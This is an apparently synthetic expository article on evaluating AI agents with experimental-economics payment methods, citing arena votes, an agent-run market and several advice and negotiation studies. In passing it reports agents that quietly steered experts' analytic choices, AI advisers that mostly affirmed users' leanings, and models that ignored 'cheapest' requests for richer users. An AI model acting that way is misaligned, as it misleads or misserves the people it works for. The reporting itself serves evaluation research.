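# Paying for Truthful Answers: Experimental Economics Methods for Evaluating AI Agents That Decide for People

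## Delegates, principals and what it means to pay for truthful answers

An AI agent is a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language and acts on it by searching, comparing, buying, investing or negotiating for someone. Evaluating such an agent means finding out how well its decisions serve the person it acts for. Experimental economics, which studies decisions under controlled conditions and usually for real money, has methods for this. Experimenters pay participants according to their choices, instructions and predictions, and set the payment rules so that participants earn the most by answering truthfully.

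A principal is a person who has someone else decide for them and bears the consequences. The delegate is whoever makes the decision, such as a stockbroker, a relative or a piece of software. Economists usually call the delegate an "agent", which is confusing when the delegate is an AI agent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review article, describes the usual worry about delegation, that the two parties may have different goals, information and risks. For example, a broker who earns a commission on every trade has a reason to trade too much.

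Ellis and Huang (2026) point out in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that even an AI agent with no wishes of its own can choose badly if the principal cannot fully say what she wants. In their example, a traveler tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover. She would have ruled that out if she had thought of it, but the agent may already have bought a nonrefundable ticket.

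Some invented numbers make the case easier to discuss. Say the agent paid $1,150 for a ticket with a 19-hour wait in Los Angeles, and that for $1,210 it could have had a two-hour connection. Did it do its job? It followed the instruction to the letter, so the answer depends on what the evaluator measures, and there are four candidates:

- what the agent chose, which is the $1,150 ticket;
- what the principal would have chosen from the same list of fares, perhaps the $1,210 ticket;
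- what the principal expected the agent to choose, before she saw the booking;
- whether she would let the agent book her next trip, which is her delegation decision.

These can occur in any combination. The match rate is the share of bookings, over many bookings, in which the agent picks what the principal independently picks. A traveler who knows that her agent has a low match rate checks every booking and comes to little harm. The harm falls mainly on travelers who expect a high match rate and don't get it. Because people decide whether to delegate based on what they expect, many may use a bad agent while a good one goes unused.

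A single experiment can measure all four. Ellis and Huang used choices between lotteries instead of flights. Their participants chose for themselves, an AI model chose on their behalf, and the participants guessed how many of its choices would match their own. The participants also decided which of two versions of the agent should act for them, one that had seen their past choices or one that had read their written instructions.

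### How evaluators usually judge agents

Most evaluations of AI systems measure something else. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) sorts current practice into automated benchmarks, human preference and, more recently, language models acting as judges. User surveys are another source of evidence.

The best-known source of human preferences is Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can compare language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or rejects both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Such a vote is a preference rating, meaning an unpaid judgement of an agent or its output.

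Researchers have used the same format to compare agents that carry out tasks. In Arena's Code Arena, according to *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), users ask two anonymous models to build a website and vote for the site they prefer. *BrowserArena* (2025) had people submit tasks that require navigating real websites and then vote left, right or tie. It omitted a "both are bad" option to learn which agent got further when both failed. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for agents that operate a whole desktop. Two systems carry out the same task at the same time on identical virtual machines. A judge, who need not be the person who submitted the task, watches both replays, inspects both results and then picks a side, declares a tie, declares both unacceptable or abstains.

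To get a ranking out of such votes, Kovuru and Jannu use the Bradley-Terry model, as Chatbot Arena did before them. The model assigns each system a positive strength $s$ and puts the probability that people prefer A to B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

A system of strength 3 should therefore win three votes in four against a system of strength 1. The strengths describe how often people prefer one output to another, but not how much anyone would give up to have the better one, or whether the voter would have picked either output unaided.

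Satisfaction scores rate a single conversation rather than comparing it with another. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read customer-service conversations and rated them for satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether a customer would return. A score of five or more on the seven-point satisfaction scale counted as satisfied. Language models had played the customers, so none of the raters had a parcel return or flight change of their own to resolve.

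A task benchmark has no respondent. Its author writes the tasks in advance, along with a program or marking scheme for judging whether the agent succeeded. On the airline tasks that Bodhwani and colleagues used, the check covers the state of the booking database after the conversation and what the agent told the customer. This provides hard evidence that satisfaction scores cannot, and anyone can reproduce it. But as Kovuru and Jannu observe, the checker is based on its author's idea of success, and for open-ended work the right standard often depends on who asked. For example, a checker written for "buy the cheapest flight" would pass the flight with the 19-hour layover.

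*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that votes on single answers miss pricing, interface design, reliability over long use and the accumulated satisfaction that determines which service people stay with. A survey can ask about all of these. It can also ask people directly about delegation, such as whether they would let an agent book their next flight, but no flight is booked whatever they answer.

In votes, scores and surveys, respondents give an opinion, often after seeing the result, and what they receive does not depend on their answer. The opinion may well be sincere, but an evaluator still has to infer from it what the principal would have chosen, expected or delegated.

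### Incentive compatibility

Economists prefer to attach a consequence to the answer, and the consequence has to be the right one. A payment rule is incentive compatible if a participant does best under it by choosing or reporting truthfully. Two versions of one question show the difference:

If a traveler is told, "Pick one of these two tickets and it is yours," she does best by picking the ticket she prefers. If she is instead told, "Pick one of these two tickets and earn $5 if most people pick the same one," she does best by picking the ticket she thinks most people will pick, even if she prefers the other.

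Both versions involve real stakes and would make her think, but only the first is incentive compatible as a measure of her preferences. The second could be a reasonable way to measure what she believes about other people. So knowing that participants were paid is little assurance without knowing what the payment rewarded.

The property is also easy to lose when an experiment contains more than one decision. In their handbook chapter *Incentives*, Cox and Sadiraj call a payment rule incompatible if it gives someone who prefers option *a* to option *b* a reason to choose *b* when that choice is one of many. Suppose a participant will receive the proceeds of ten investment choices. She may prefer the risky fund to the safe one in any single choice but still take the safe one in the tenth because she already holds nine risky ones, so her tenth answer doesn't show which fund she would pick if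 it were her only choice. Cox and Sadiraj consider such rules widespread in published experiments. A common remedy is to pay for one decision drawn at random, known as random problem selection, although this too works only under certain conditions.

### Smith's conditions for a controlled experiment

Incentive compatibility concerns the form of the payment. Whether the payment actually governs what people do is a separate question. The standard account of it comes from Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his work on experiments. Smith set out the theory in *Experimental economics* (1976) and extended it in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Three of his conditions matter most.

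Participants must want more of the reward. In the wording of Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, someone with a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much reward they yield will always take the larger. Smith called this nonsatiation. It looks too obvious to state, but it saves the experimenter a great deal of trouble. Let $M(a)$ be the money a participant earns, with certainty, by taking action $a$, and let $u$ be the value she puts on money. If $u$ always rises with money, then

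$$\arg\max_a \, u(M(a)) = \arg\max_a \, M(a).$$

The action that is best for her is the action that pays most, and the experimenter can work out which one that is without knowing anything about $u$. (Once the payoffs are uncertain, her attitude to risk comes back in.)

The reward must also depend on what participants do, and they must know how, a condition Smith calls saliency. A fee for showing up is not salient, because everyone gets it whatever they choose (Healy 2026, *ExpEcon Methods*, lecture slides). For the same reason, a flat fee for completing a hundred ratings does not make the ratings paid answers in the economist's sense.

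The reward must also outweigh the participants' other motives, a condition Smith called dominance. If comparing twenty itineraries takes ten minutes, and a careful choice earns only ten cents more than a careless one, a sensible participant will pick the first itinerary. Smith wrote the participant's utility as $U(M, E)$, where $E$ is the effort needed to earn the reward $M$, and advised making the reward large relative to the difficulty of the task. Participants may also want to please the researcher, or to make the AI look clever or stupid.

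(On credit: Cox and Sadiraj trace saliency and dominance to a 1981 chapter by Louis Wilde, and note that Smith did so too.)

Healy's slides list two further precepts from the 1982 article. Privacy means that participants see only their own payoffs, which keeps envy and generosity out of the data. Parallelism is the presumption that what holds in the laboratory also holds outside it under similar conditions, and anyone who tests a shopping agent on lotteries relies heavily on it. When critics complained that experiments are unrealistic, Smith asked for field data showing a difference, and without such data he regarded the complaint as speculation. He seems a little too quick to dismiss it in the case of AI agents, since a lottery has two or three features that matter and a flight has dozens, any of which a principal may forget to mention.

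Smith had markets in mind, and his experiments mostly used induced values, which the experimenter creates by announcing what each outcome will earn participants. An AI delegate usually has to serve tastes that people already have. Smith's conditions still apply if the reward is the thing being chosen. The traveler must care which ticket she gets, her answer must affect which one she gets, and the difference must matter enough to her to be worth some thought.

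### Why economists pay, and whom

Cox and Sadiraj explain why experimenters pay participants by comparing two choices. The experimenter wants to see the choice a participant would make if she understood everything and thinking took no effort. The participant makes the choice that is best for her after accounting for effort, and the experimenter cannot observe how much effort she counted. Larger salient rewards bring the two choices closer together because a lazy answer then loses her more money. They do not help someone who has misunderstood the task and is sure she hasn't, so Cox and Sadiraj recommend practice for her.

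Smith accepted that people can play a role well enough without money in simple tasks. But he objected that the values they imagine tend to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs" (quoted in Gneezy, 2026, *Experimental methods*).

Gneezy, an experimental economist, thinks his field has become too attached to the rule. If people already know what they like and have no reason to hide it, payment should in theory add nothing. It can also do harm. A small payment may suggest to people that the task is unimportant, a very large one may make them perform worse under pressure, and a complicated payment rule may confuse them more than it motivates them. Niederle (2025), in *Experiments*, adds that paying in money may itself introduce motives, such as altruism, that the experimenter did not mean to study. These are good reasons to keep payment rules simple and to ask what problem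 payment is meant to solve for each question. The objections are weaker for AI delegates than they might be elsewhere, because writing a good instruction or predicting what an agent will do takes real effort.

Payment also works only if participants believe they will receive it, which is one reason experimental economists refuse to lie to them. An evaluator who announces that the agent's choice will count has to carry out that choice, even if it means booking the participant a flight with a layover.

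Experimenters pay the human participant, not the model. Typing "you will earn $10 for a good answer" into a prompt only gives the model more text to process. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the model received a person's past choices or written instructions and returned a list of lottery picks. The person might receive the winnings from those picks, and so had a reason to instruct the model well. Everything above about wanting, effort and rival motives therefore applies to the principal, not to the model being tested.

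### The order of the work

An evaluator of the flight agent would first ask whether ratings or a survey would be enough, since they are far cheaper than tickets. If not, the evaluator chooses which routes and fares to include and the standard for judging the agent, which might be the traveler's own taste or a goal the evaluator assigns. The evaluator then sets the payment rule, which determines which of the traveler's many answers will count. The traveler writes her instructions, the agent chooses, and she receives what it chose. The evaluator also asks her to predict the agent's choices and pays her for accuracy using a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a stated probability according to what then happens. She then decides whether to hand over the next booking, and at what price. The technical work is to run the agent, which may answer the same request differently on different days, and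 to score its choices against the traveler's.

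## Where ratings and survey answers part from paid outcomes

Paying people is worthwhile only where ratings would lead to a different conclusion. Several recent experiments recorded both people's opinions of an AI agent or adviser and the results of using it. The opinions and results often didn't match, but the reasons varied between experiments, and payment would have removed only some of them.

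### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to the case of a shopping agent. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees as principals. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned each interview into instructions for an agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat channels, and no human could step in once they had started. Afterwards, each employee received a gift card worth $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

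Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only Run A counted. Its agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Participants filled in a survey before learning which run counted.

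The comparison between the models comes mainly from Runs B and C, where people were randomly assigned Opus or Haiku. People made about two more deals when Opus represented them (p = 0.001). Forty-four items sold in both runs, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. For example, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku, and a broken folding bike sold for $65 and $38, with the same buyer and seller both times.

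Anthropic estimated from all 782 deals in the four runs that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. The median price was $12. Run A had 186 two-party deals among 69 people, so the average participant took part in about 5.4. If half of those were sales and half purchases, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost that person about $14 in worse prices. The true figure may be lower, because Opus agents may also have found better opportunities to trade.

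The survey answers showed almost none of this. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction with a deal was 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.378). Participants also ranked the four bundles of goods their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher.

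A sign test asks how often a split like that would arise if the model made no difference and each person were equally likely to prefer either run. The chance that 17 or more of 28 people would favor Opus is

$$P(X \ge 17) = \frac{1}{2^{28}}\sum_{k=17}^{28}\binom{28}{k} = \frac{46{,}295{,}513}{268{,}435{,}456} \approx 0.172.$$

An equally uneven split in favor of Haiku would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided p-value, or 0.345. If people had no real preference between the models, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about one time in three.

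Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. That may be true, but 28 rankings are too few to establish it. The test would have reached the usual 5% threshold only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred their Opus run. Even if 70% of people in general preferred their Opus run, which is a fairly strong tendency, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about 53% of the time.

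The rankings also had no consequences for participants. Someone who skimmed the four lists of second-hand goods and ranked them carelessly lost nothing, and the goods from Runs B and C never changed hands. Careful rankings might have been the same, since a liking for one particular book could easily outweigh $14. To find out, Anthropic could have drawn one participant and two of the four runs at random and carried out whichever run that participant had ranked higher, which would have made honest ranking everyone's best strategy.

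The fairness ratings measure whether a price seems fair, not how much the seller wants it. A seller may think both $38 and $65 are fair for a broken bike and still much prefer to get $65.

### Liking an agent and doing better with it

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held colored chips, and the experimenters privately told each player what every color was worth to them. Because they had set these "induced values" themselves, the experimenters knew what the chips were worth to each player, which in a market for used goods only the owners know. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game picked one of them at random to make the trade. A player's surplus was the rise in the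 value of their chips. Players received $10 for taking part, plus a bonus of about $4.50 that depended on their average surplus over three games.

Players had a different kind of AI help in each game, in random order, and could ignore it on any turn. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or revise. The Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used the same underlying model.

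At the end, the experimenters asked players which mode they would want if they played again. The Advisor got 44% of the answers, the Delegate 19% and the Coach 15%, while 21% wanted none of them. But the Advisor had the smallest estimated effect on surplus. Groups without AI captured 53.7% of the largest surplus their chips allowed. Access to the Delegate raised that share by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor.

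Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. Players with the Advisor or Coach often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, even though trades that began with an AI proposal created more value than trades players devised themselves. These players tended to make cautious, even-looking swaps instead, such as one chip for one chip.

The evidence for the Delegate's advantage is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Taken alone, the gain is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues compared three modes with the same baseline, which made a chance finding more likely, and after they correct for this, the p-value is 0.10. The baseline also comes from an earlier study, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. The model's speed may also have mattered, because it took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to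 respond, which left players with the Advisor or Coach less time to think about its suggestions.

Players who preferred the Advisor were not obviously making a mistake. The estimated gain to an individual from being in a Delegate game was only 2.8 percentage points, and some of that came from other players' delegating. The instructions had also deliberately left out that the AI outperformed people. Players were more willing to delegate during the game than the survey suggests. With a bonus at stake, 65% used the Delegate for at least one proposal and 72% used the Advisor, a far smaller gap than the one between 19% and 44% in the survey. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a player might try a mode once without choosing it for next time, but the survey alone would have made delegation look rather unpopular.

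People can also rate an adviser highly without the advice changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The experimenters promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision beforehand in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or not to discuss it at all.

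People rated the AI as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, each by more than 0.9 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who chatted with the AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who chatted with a human about three times in four. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

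That result does not show that advice had no effect. Donations were £4.60 lower with AI advice than with no advice, and the test statistic implies a margin of error of a little under £6, so the AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1. The evidence that AI and human advisers had the same effect is stronger, though still moderate. The data were about five times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative that Maier and colleagues tested.

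The chats offer an explanation. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, and advisers who recommend similar amounts will probably have similar influence, however differently people feel about them. Asked for its own decision outside a conversation, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries, so its questionnaire answers would have been a poor guide to its advice. The AI also affirmed what people were inclined to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for humans. People who found an adviser more agreeable in this way also tended to see it as less manipulative, so ranking advisers by rated trustworthiness would partly reward them for agreeing.

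Ratings sometimes agree with paid outcomes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with canvassers from a professional fundraising firm by measuring how much of a £1 bonus people actually donated. People gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus after talking to the AI, and they also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven qualities the experimenters expected to encourage giving. The AI in this experiment was trying to raise money, whereas the AI in the experiment by Maier and colleagues was helping people decide. Ratings of persuasiveness may be more informative about an agent whose job is to persuade.

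### Influence that people do not report

People surveyed about how much an agent affected their decision may not know. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference a dataset and an AI coding agent. The specialists had about an hour to work out how an advisory program had affected a fictional cooperative's farms and to recommend whether to expand or end the program.

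*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes analysts who had to make four judgment calls, each with two defensible options. For instance, they had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each call, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent was instructed to make an honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know the option had been assigned.

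Participants agreed with the agent 86% of the time. A coin flip had chosen the agent's side, so they would have agreed half the time if it had no influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, but 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

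A coin flip also set the agent's view on the final recommendation. This view had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices fed into the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations from the agent's assigned views alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

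The experiment exaggerates how hard an agent would normally push, because the researchers told this one to take sides. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. It also describes a check in which an agent with no assigned view chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary users of such an agent would all get much the same push, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

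The coin flips revealed this influence because they made the agent's opinion independent of everything else about the task and the analyst. Asking the analysts more carefully would not have uncovered it, and paying them for a truthful account probably would not have either, because people can only report what they have noticed.

People can be wrong about their reasons in much simpler cases. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, a 2026 study, people ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted an AI's help with writing, but urgency had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort the writing would take had a correlation of about 0.6. People had ranked effort close to urgency, so their main mistake was overrating urgency. An assistant designed from the survey answers would offer help at the wrong moments.

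### Does paying people change what they answer?

None of the experiments so far asked the same question of a paid group and an unpaid one, so they cannot isolate the effect of payment. Economists have studied that effect for decades, mostly without AI. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments with no, low or high performance-based pay. The most common finding was that pay did not change average performance, although it usually made answers less varied. Pay did often improve performance on judgment tasks where extra effort produces better answers. It also made people less generous and less willing to take risks. Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher pay alone had eliminated irrational behavior.

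The case for paying is stronger when people are asked what something is worth. They tend to name higher prices when they will not have to pay them, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies that asked for hypothetical and real prices in the same way. In the median comparison the hypothetical price was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few it was many times higher. At the median ratio, someone who says a booking agent is worth $20 a month would pay about $15. Because the ratio varies so widely, dividing every survey answer by 1.35 would be a poor correction.

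That makes one result from Anthropic's market hard to interpret. In a survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. But they were enthusiastic volunteers from the company that makes the agent, and they didn't actually have to pay.

Hypothetical stakes can also mislead about how much risk people will accept. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries and then multiplied the prizes by 20 or more. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real, but not when they were imaginary. An evaluator who asked people how boldly an agent should invest $10,000 of pretend savings could therefore instruct it to take more risk than they would accept with real money.

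Other comparisons find little difference between paid and hypothetical answers. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2023) asked 2,043 people in Spain, Nigeria and Britain to choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. Some received what they chose, some had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, and others chose hypothetically. The answers were mostly the same across the three groups. This fits Gneezy's doubts about paying people who already know what they like. Payment is probably unnecessary when asking a traveler whether she prefers an aisle seat, but probably necessary when asking what she would give up to get one.

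Evidence on payment and AI together comes from Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people in all, they asked hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They had picked details that the AI tool in the experiment almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the paid versions they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering pays on average only when

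$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

One of the experiments, with 843 people, reminded the paid participants of the stakes before every question. Its results were as follows.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI on request, unpaid | AI on request, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

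Payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and it increased the number of correct answers among those with access to the AI. An unpaid version would have exaggerated how much people rely on bad advice. But payment didn't come close to undoing the AI's effect. Even with money at stake, people who could consult the AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, and fewer than one in five of their answers was correct. At 10 cents a question, they lost between six and seven cents per answer on average.

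They presumably did so because they believed the answers. In an earlier experiment in the series, paid participants' confidence averaged 73.5 with the AI and 37.7 without it. Someone who is 73.5% sure should answer under this payment rule, and should still answer if the payment were ten times larger. This is the confident misunderstanding that Cox and Sadiraj warned about. A good payment rule gets people to act on their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

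### What money may leave out

A defender of ratings can object that surplus and sale prices are too narrow a standard. One player in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues liked the Advisor because "I still have full control." A participant in Anthropic's market, who was trading with coworkers, told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." If his agent sold his things cheaply and left everyone on good terms, it did what he asked, but it would count as a failure if judged by price alone. Satisfaction ratings might reflect that it did what he wanted.

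The objection is a good one against judging agents by earnings alone, but it has less force against paid choices. Suppose the coworker had to choose between an agent that would sell his bike for $65 after hard bargaining and one that would sell it pleasantly for $50, and that his choice would be carried out. If he picked the pleasant agent, that would show the pleasant sale was worth at least $15 more to him than the hard bargaining. Experimenters can measure the value of keeping control in the same way, by seeing how much people give up to decide for themselves, whereas a rating shows only that people like deciding for themselves.

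Ratings also mix such tastes with beliefs that may be mistaken. Another player in the bargaining experiment wanted no AI and gave as a reason, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." That is a claim about performance, and the surplus figures are relevant to it. Seeing those figures might change the player's mind if their real reason is confidence in their own judgment, but shouldn't if they simply enjoy bargaining. A single question about which mode people prefer can't distinguish between these reasons.

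### What payment fixes and what it doesn't

Paying people based on their answers gives them a reason to answer carefully and not exaggerate. It would have improved the rankings in Anthropic's market and the answers about paying for an agent. It might also have improved players' answers about which mode they wanted next, if they had then had to play another game with the mode they chose.

Random assignment helps establish what caused a result. People who choose a stronger model may also own better things or write clearer instructions, and paying all of them would not remove those differences. Anthropic could attribute the price gap to the models because they were randomly assigned. Random assignment mattered for the analysts too. If the agent had given its usual opinion, their agreement would have meant little, because it might have been a sensible opinion that they would have reached anyway.

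Some questions can be answered with little more than a record of outcomes. An evaluator can learn whether Haiku sold the bike for less by comparing the two prices. But the result is only as good as the outcome the evaluator chooses to record. More deals, for instance, are not always better, since a deal that leaves someone with two identical snowboards may not benefit them. When the agent serves people's own tastes, the evaluator usually has to infer the standard from their choices, so the quality of those choices matters again.

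In the flight example, an evaluator can ask travelers whether they find the booking screen clear. To find out whether a new version of the agent gets lower fares, the evaluator can randomly assign travelers to the old or new version and compare the fares for equivalent trips. Payment becomes worth its cost when the evaluator wants to know which itinerary a traveler would really take, how carefully she would write her instructions, or how much she would pay to have someone else do the booking.

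Paying for outcomes often costs little. Zhu and colleagues paid 243 people about $1,100 in bonuses, less than half of what they spent on participation fees. In the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, at most 60 cents per person was at stake. Carrying out an agent's purchases costs more, and Anthropic's budgets alone added up to $6,900. An evaluator who can't tell whether payment matters for a particular question can run a small pilot that randomly assigns people to be paid or to answer hypothetically. If the two groups answer similarly, and the pilot was large enough to detect a difference that would matter, the rest of the study can probably use hypothetical questions.

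## Choosing the decisions and the standard the agent is judged by

Whether the $1,150 ticket with the 19-hour wait was a good booking depends on the standard. An evaluator could judge it against the traveler's instruction or her own choice. The evaluator could also assign her a goal for the experiment and see how well the agent pursued it, or ask whether any sensible traveler could have wanted that ticket. An agent can meet one standard and fail another, so the evaluator should settle on one before seeing what the agent chose.

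### Goals that the evaluator assigns

With induced values, the evaluator decides what each outcome is worth to participants, as Zhu and colleagues did with their colored chips. A flight version needs no real flights. The traveler starts with 1,500 points, loses one for every dollar of fare and 15 for every hour of waiting, and receives $1 for every 100 points left. The $1,150 ticket leaves her with

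$$1500 - 1150 - 15 \times 19 = 65 \text{ points},$$

and the $1,210 ticket with its two-hour connection leaves her with 260. The evaluator knows that the agent chose wrongly and that the mistake cost her $1.95.

This standard measures loss more cleanly than any other, and it is the same for every participant. It suits tests of skill, such as whether an agent searches thoroughly or bargains well. It is a poor test of whether an agent can learn what someone likes, because the traveler can copy the points formula into her instructions, and people rarely have such a formula for their own preferences.

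### Benchmarks from theory

Sometimes an evaluator can call a choice bad without knowing anything about the principal's tastes. If two tickets are identical except that one costs $40 more, nobody has a reason to buy the dearer one. The equivalent for lotteries is first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery A dominates lottery B if

$$P(A \ge x) \ge P(B \ge x) \text{ for every amount } x,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one amount. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then take A, however cautious or bold she is. Ellis and Huang included such pairs among their easy questions. An agent that picks a dominated lottery has made a mistake, but an agent that never does may still be far too bold for the person it serves.

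In negotiations, the best move depends on what the other side does, so evaluators can use game theory to set the standard. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain with one another in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The prompts fixed both sides' profits, so this was also a case of induced values. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is its best reply to the other's given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs by the rules of probability.

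In equilibrium the two sides would have agreed after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. Under the discount rates in the prompts, this delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the available profit. The real loss may be smaller, since software can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounting more as a stress test than as an estimate of real impatience. The most capable models took longer than the weakest ones (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and captured more of the available profit (98.9% against 91.0%). If delay loses little profit, scoring agents by how closely they match the equilibrium's timing would wrongly rank the weakest models above the most capable ones.

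An equilibrium strategy is also guaranteed to be a best reply only if the opponent plays the equilibrium too. Against other opponents, a different strategy may do better. An agent's departure from equilibrium is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake.

Signing a contract that loses money is much harder to defend. The weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that left one side with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. Judging agents by whether they avoid such contracts requires only that a party can refuse a bad deal.

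Liang and Xu's results also show why an evaluator has to say whose profit counts. The most capable of Alibaba's Qwen models kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's kept 48%. The two sides' combined earnings would not show this difference, though a seller choosing a delegate would care about little else.

### Explicit instructions

If the principal has said what she wants, the evaluator can check whether she got it. This needs no human participants, so it is cheap on a large scale. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials with 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighborhood. Depending on the trial, the models could look up a user's profile or read the user's email. In the flight task, each model searched the same 200 flights from Denver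 to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five.

Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users than to poorer users who made the same requests. Some of this could be good service, because "Find me a flight" doesn't specify a cabin class, and people with more money may well want a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether a price gap helps or harms users who make such an open request.

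When the user asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. When the user instead asked for a flight under $200, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

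The choice of standard changes which model looks worst. Averaged over every kind of request, Opus 4.8 had the largest gap between the flights it recommended to rich and poor users, at $198. On the stricter test of doing what the user asked, Gemini 2.5 Flash was about ten times worse than Opus. Most of Opus's gap evidently came from requests that left it some choice.

Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that someone of the user's means would find acceptable. Rich travelers may in fact mean this, but testing it requires real users rather than invented ones. An evaluator could have rich and poor travelers give the instruction "find the cheapest" and then pick from the same 200 flights themselves. If the rich travelers passed over the $91 fare, the instruction would be a poor statement of what they wanted, as it was for the traveler with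 the 19-hour wait. If they picked it, this interpretation would not justify the models' choices.

### The principal's own choices

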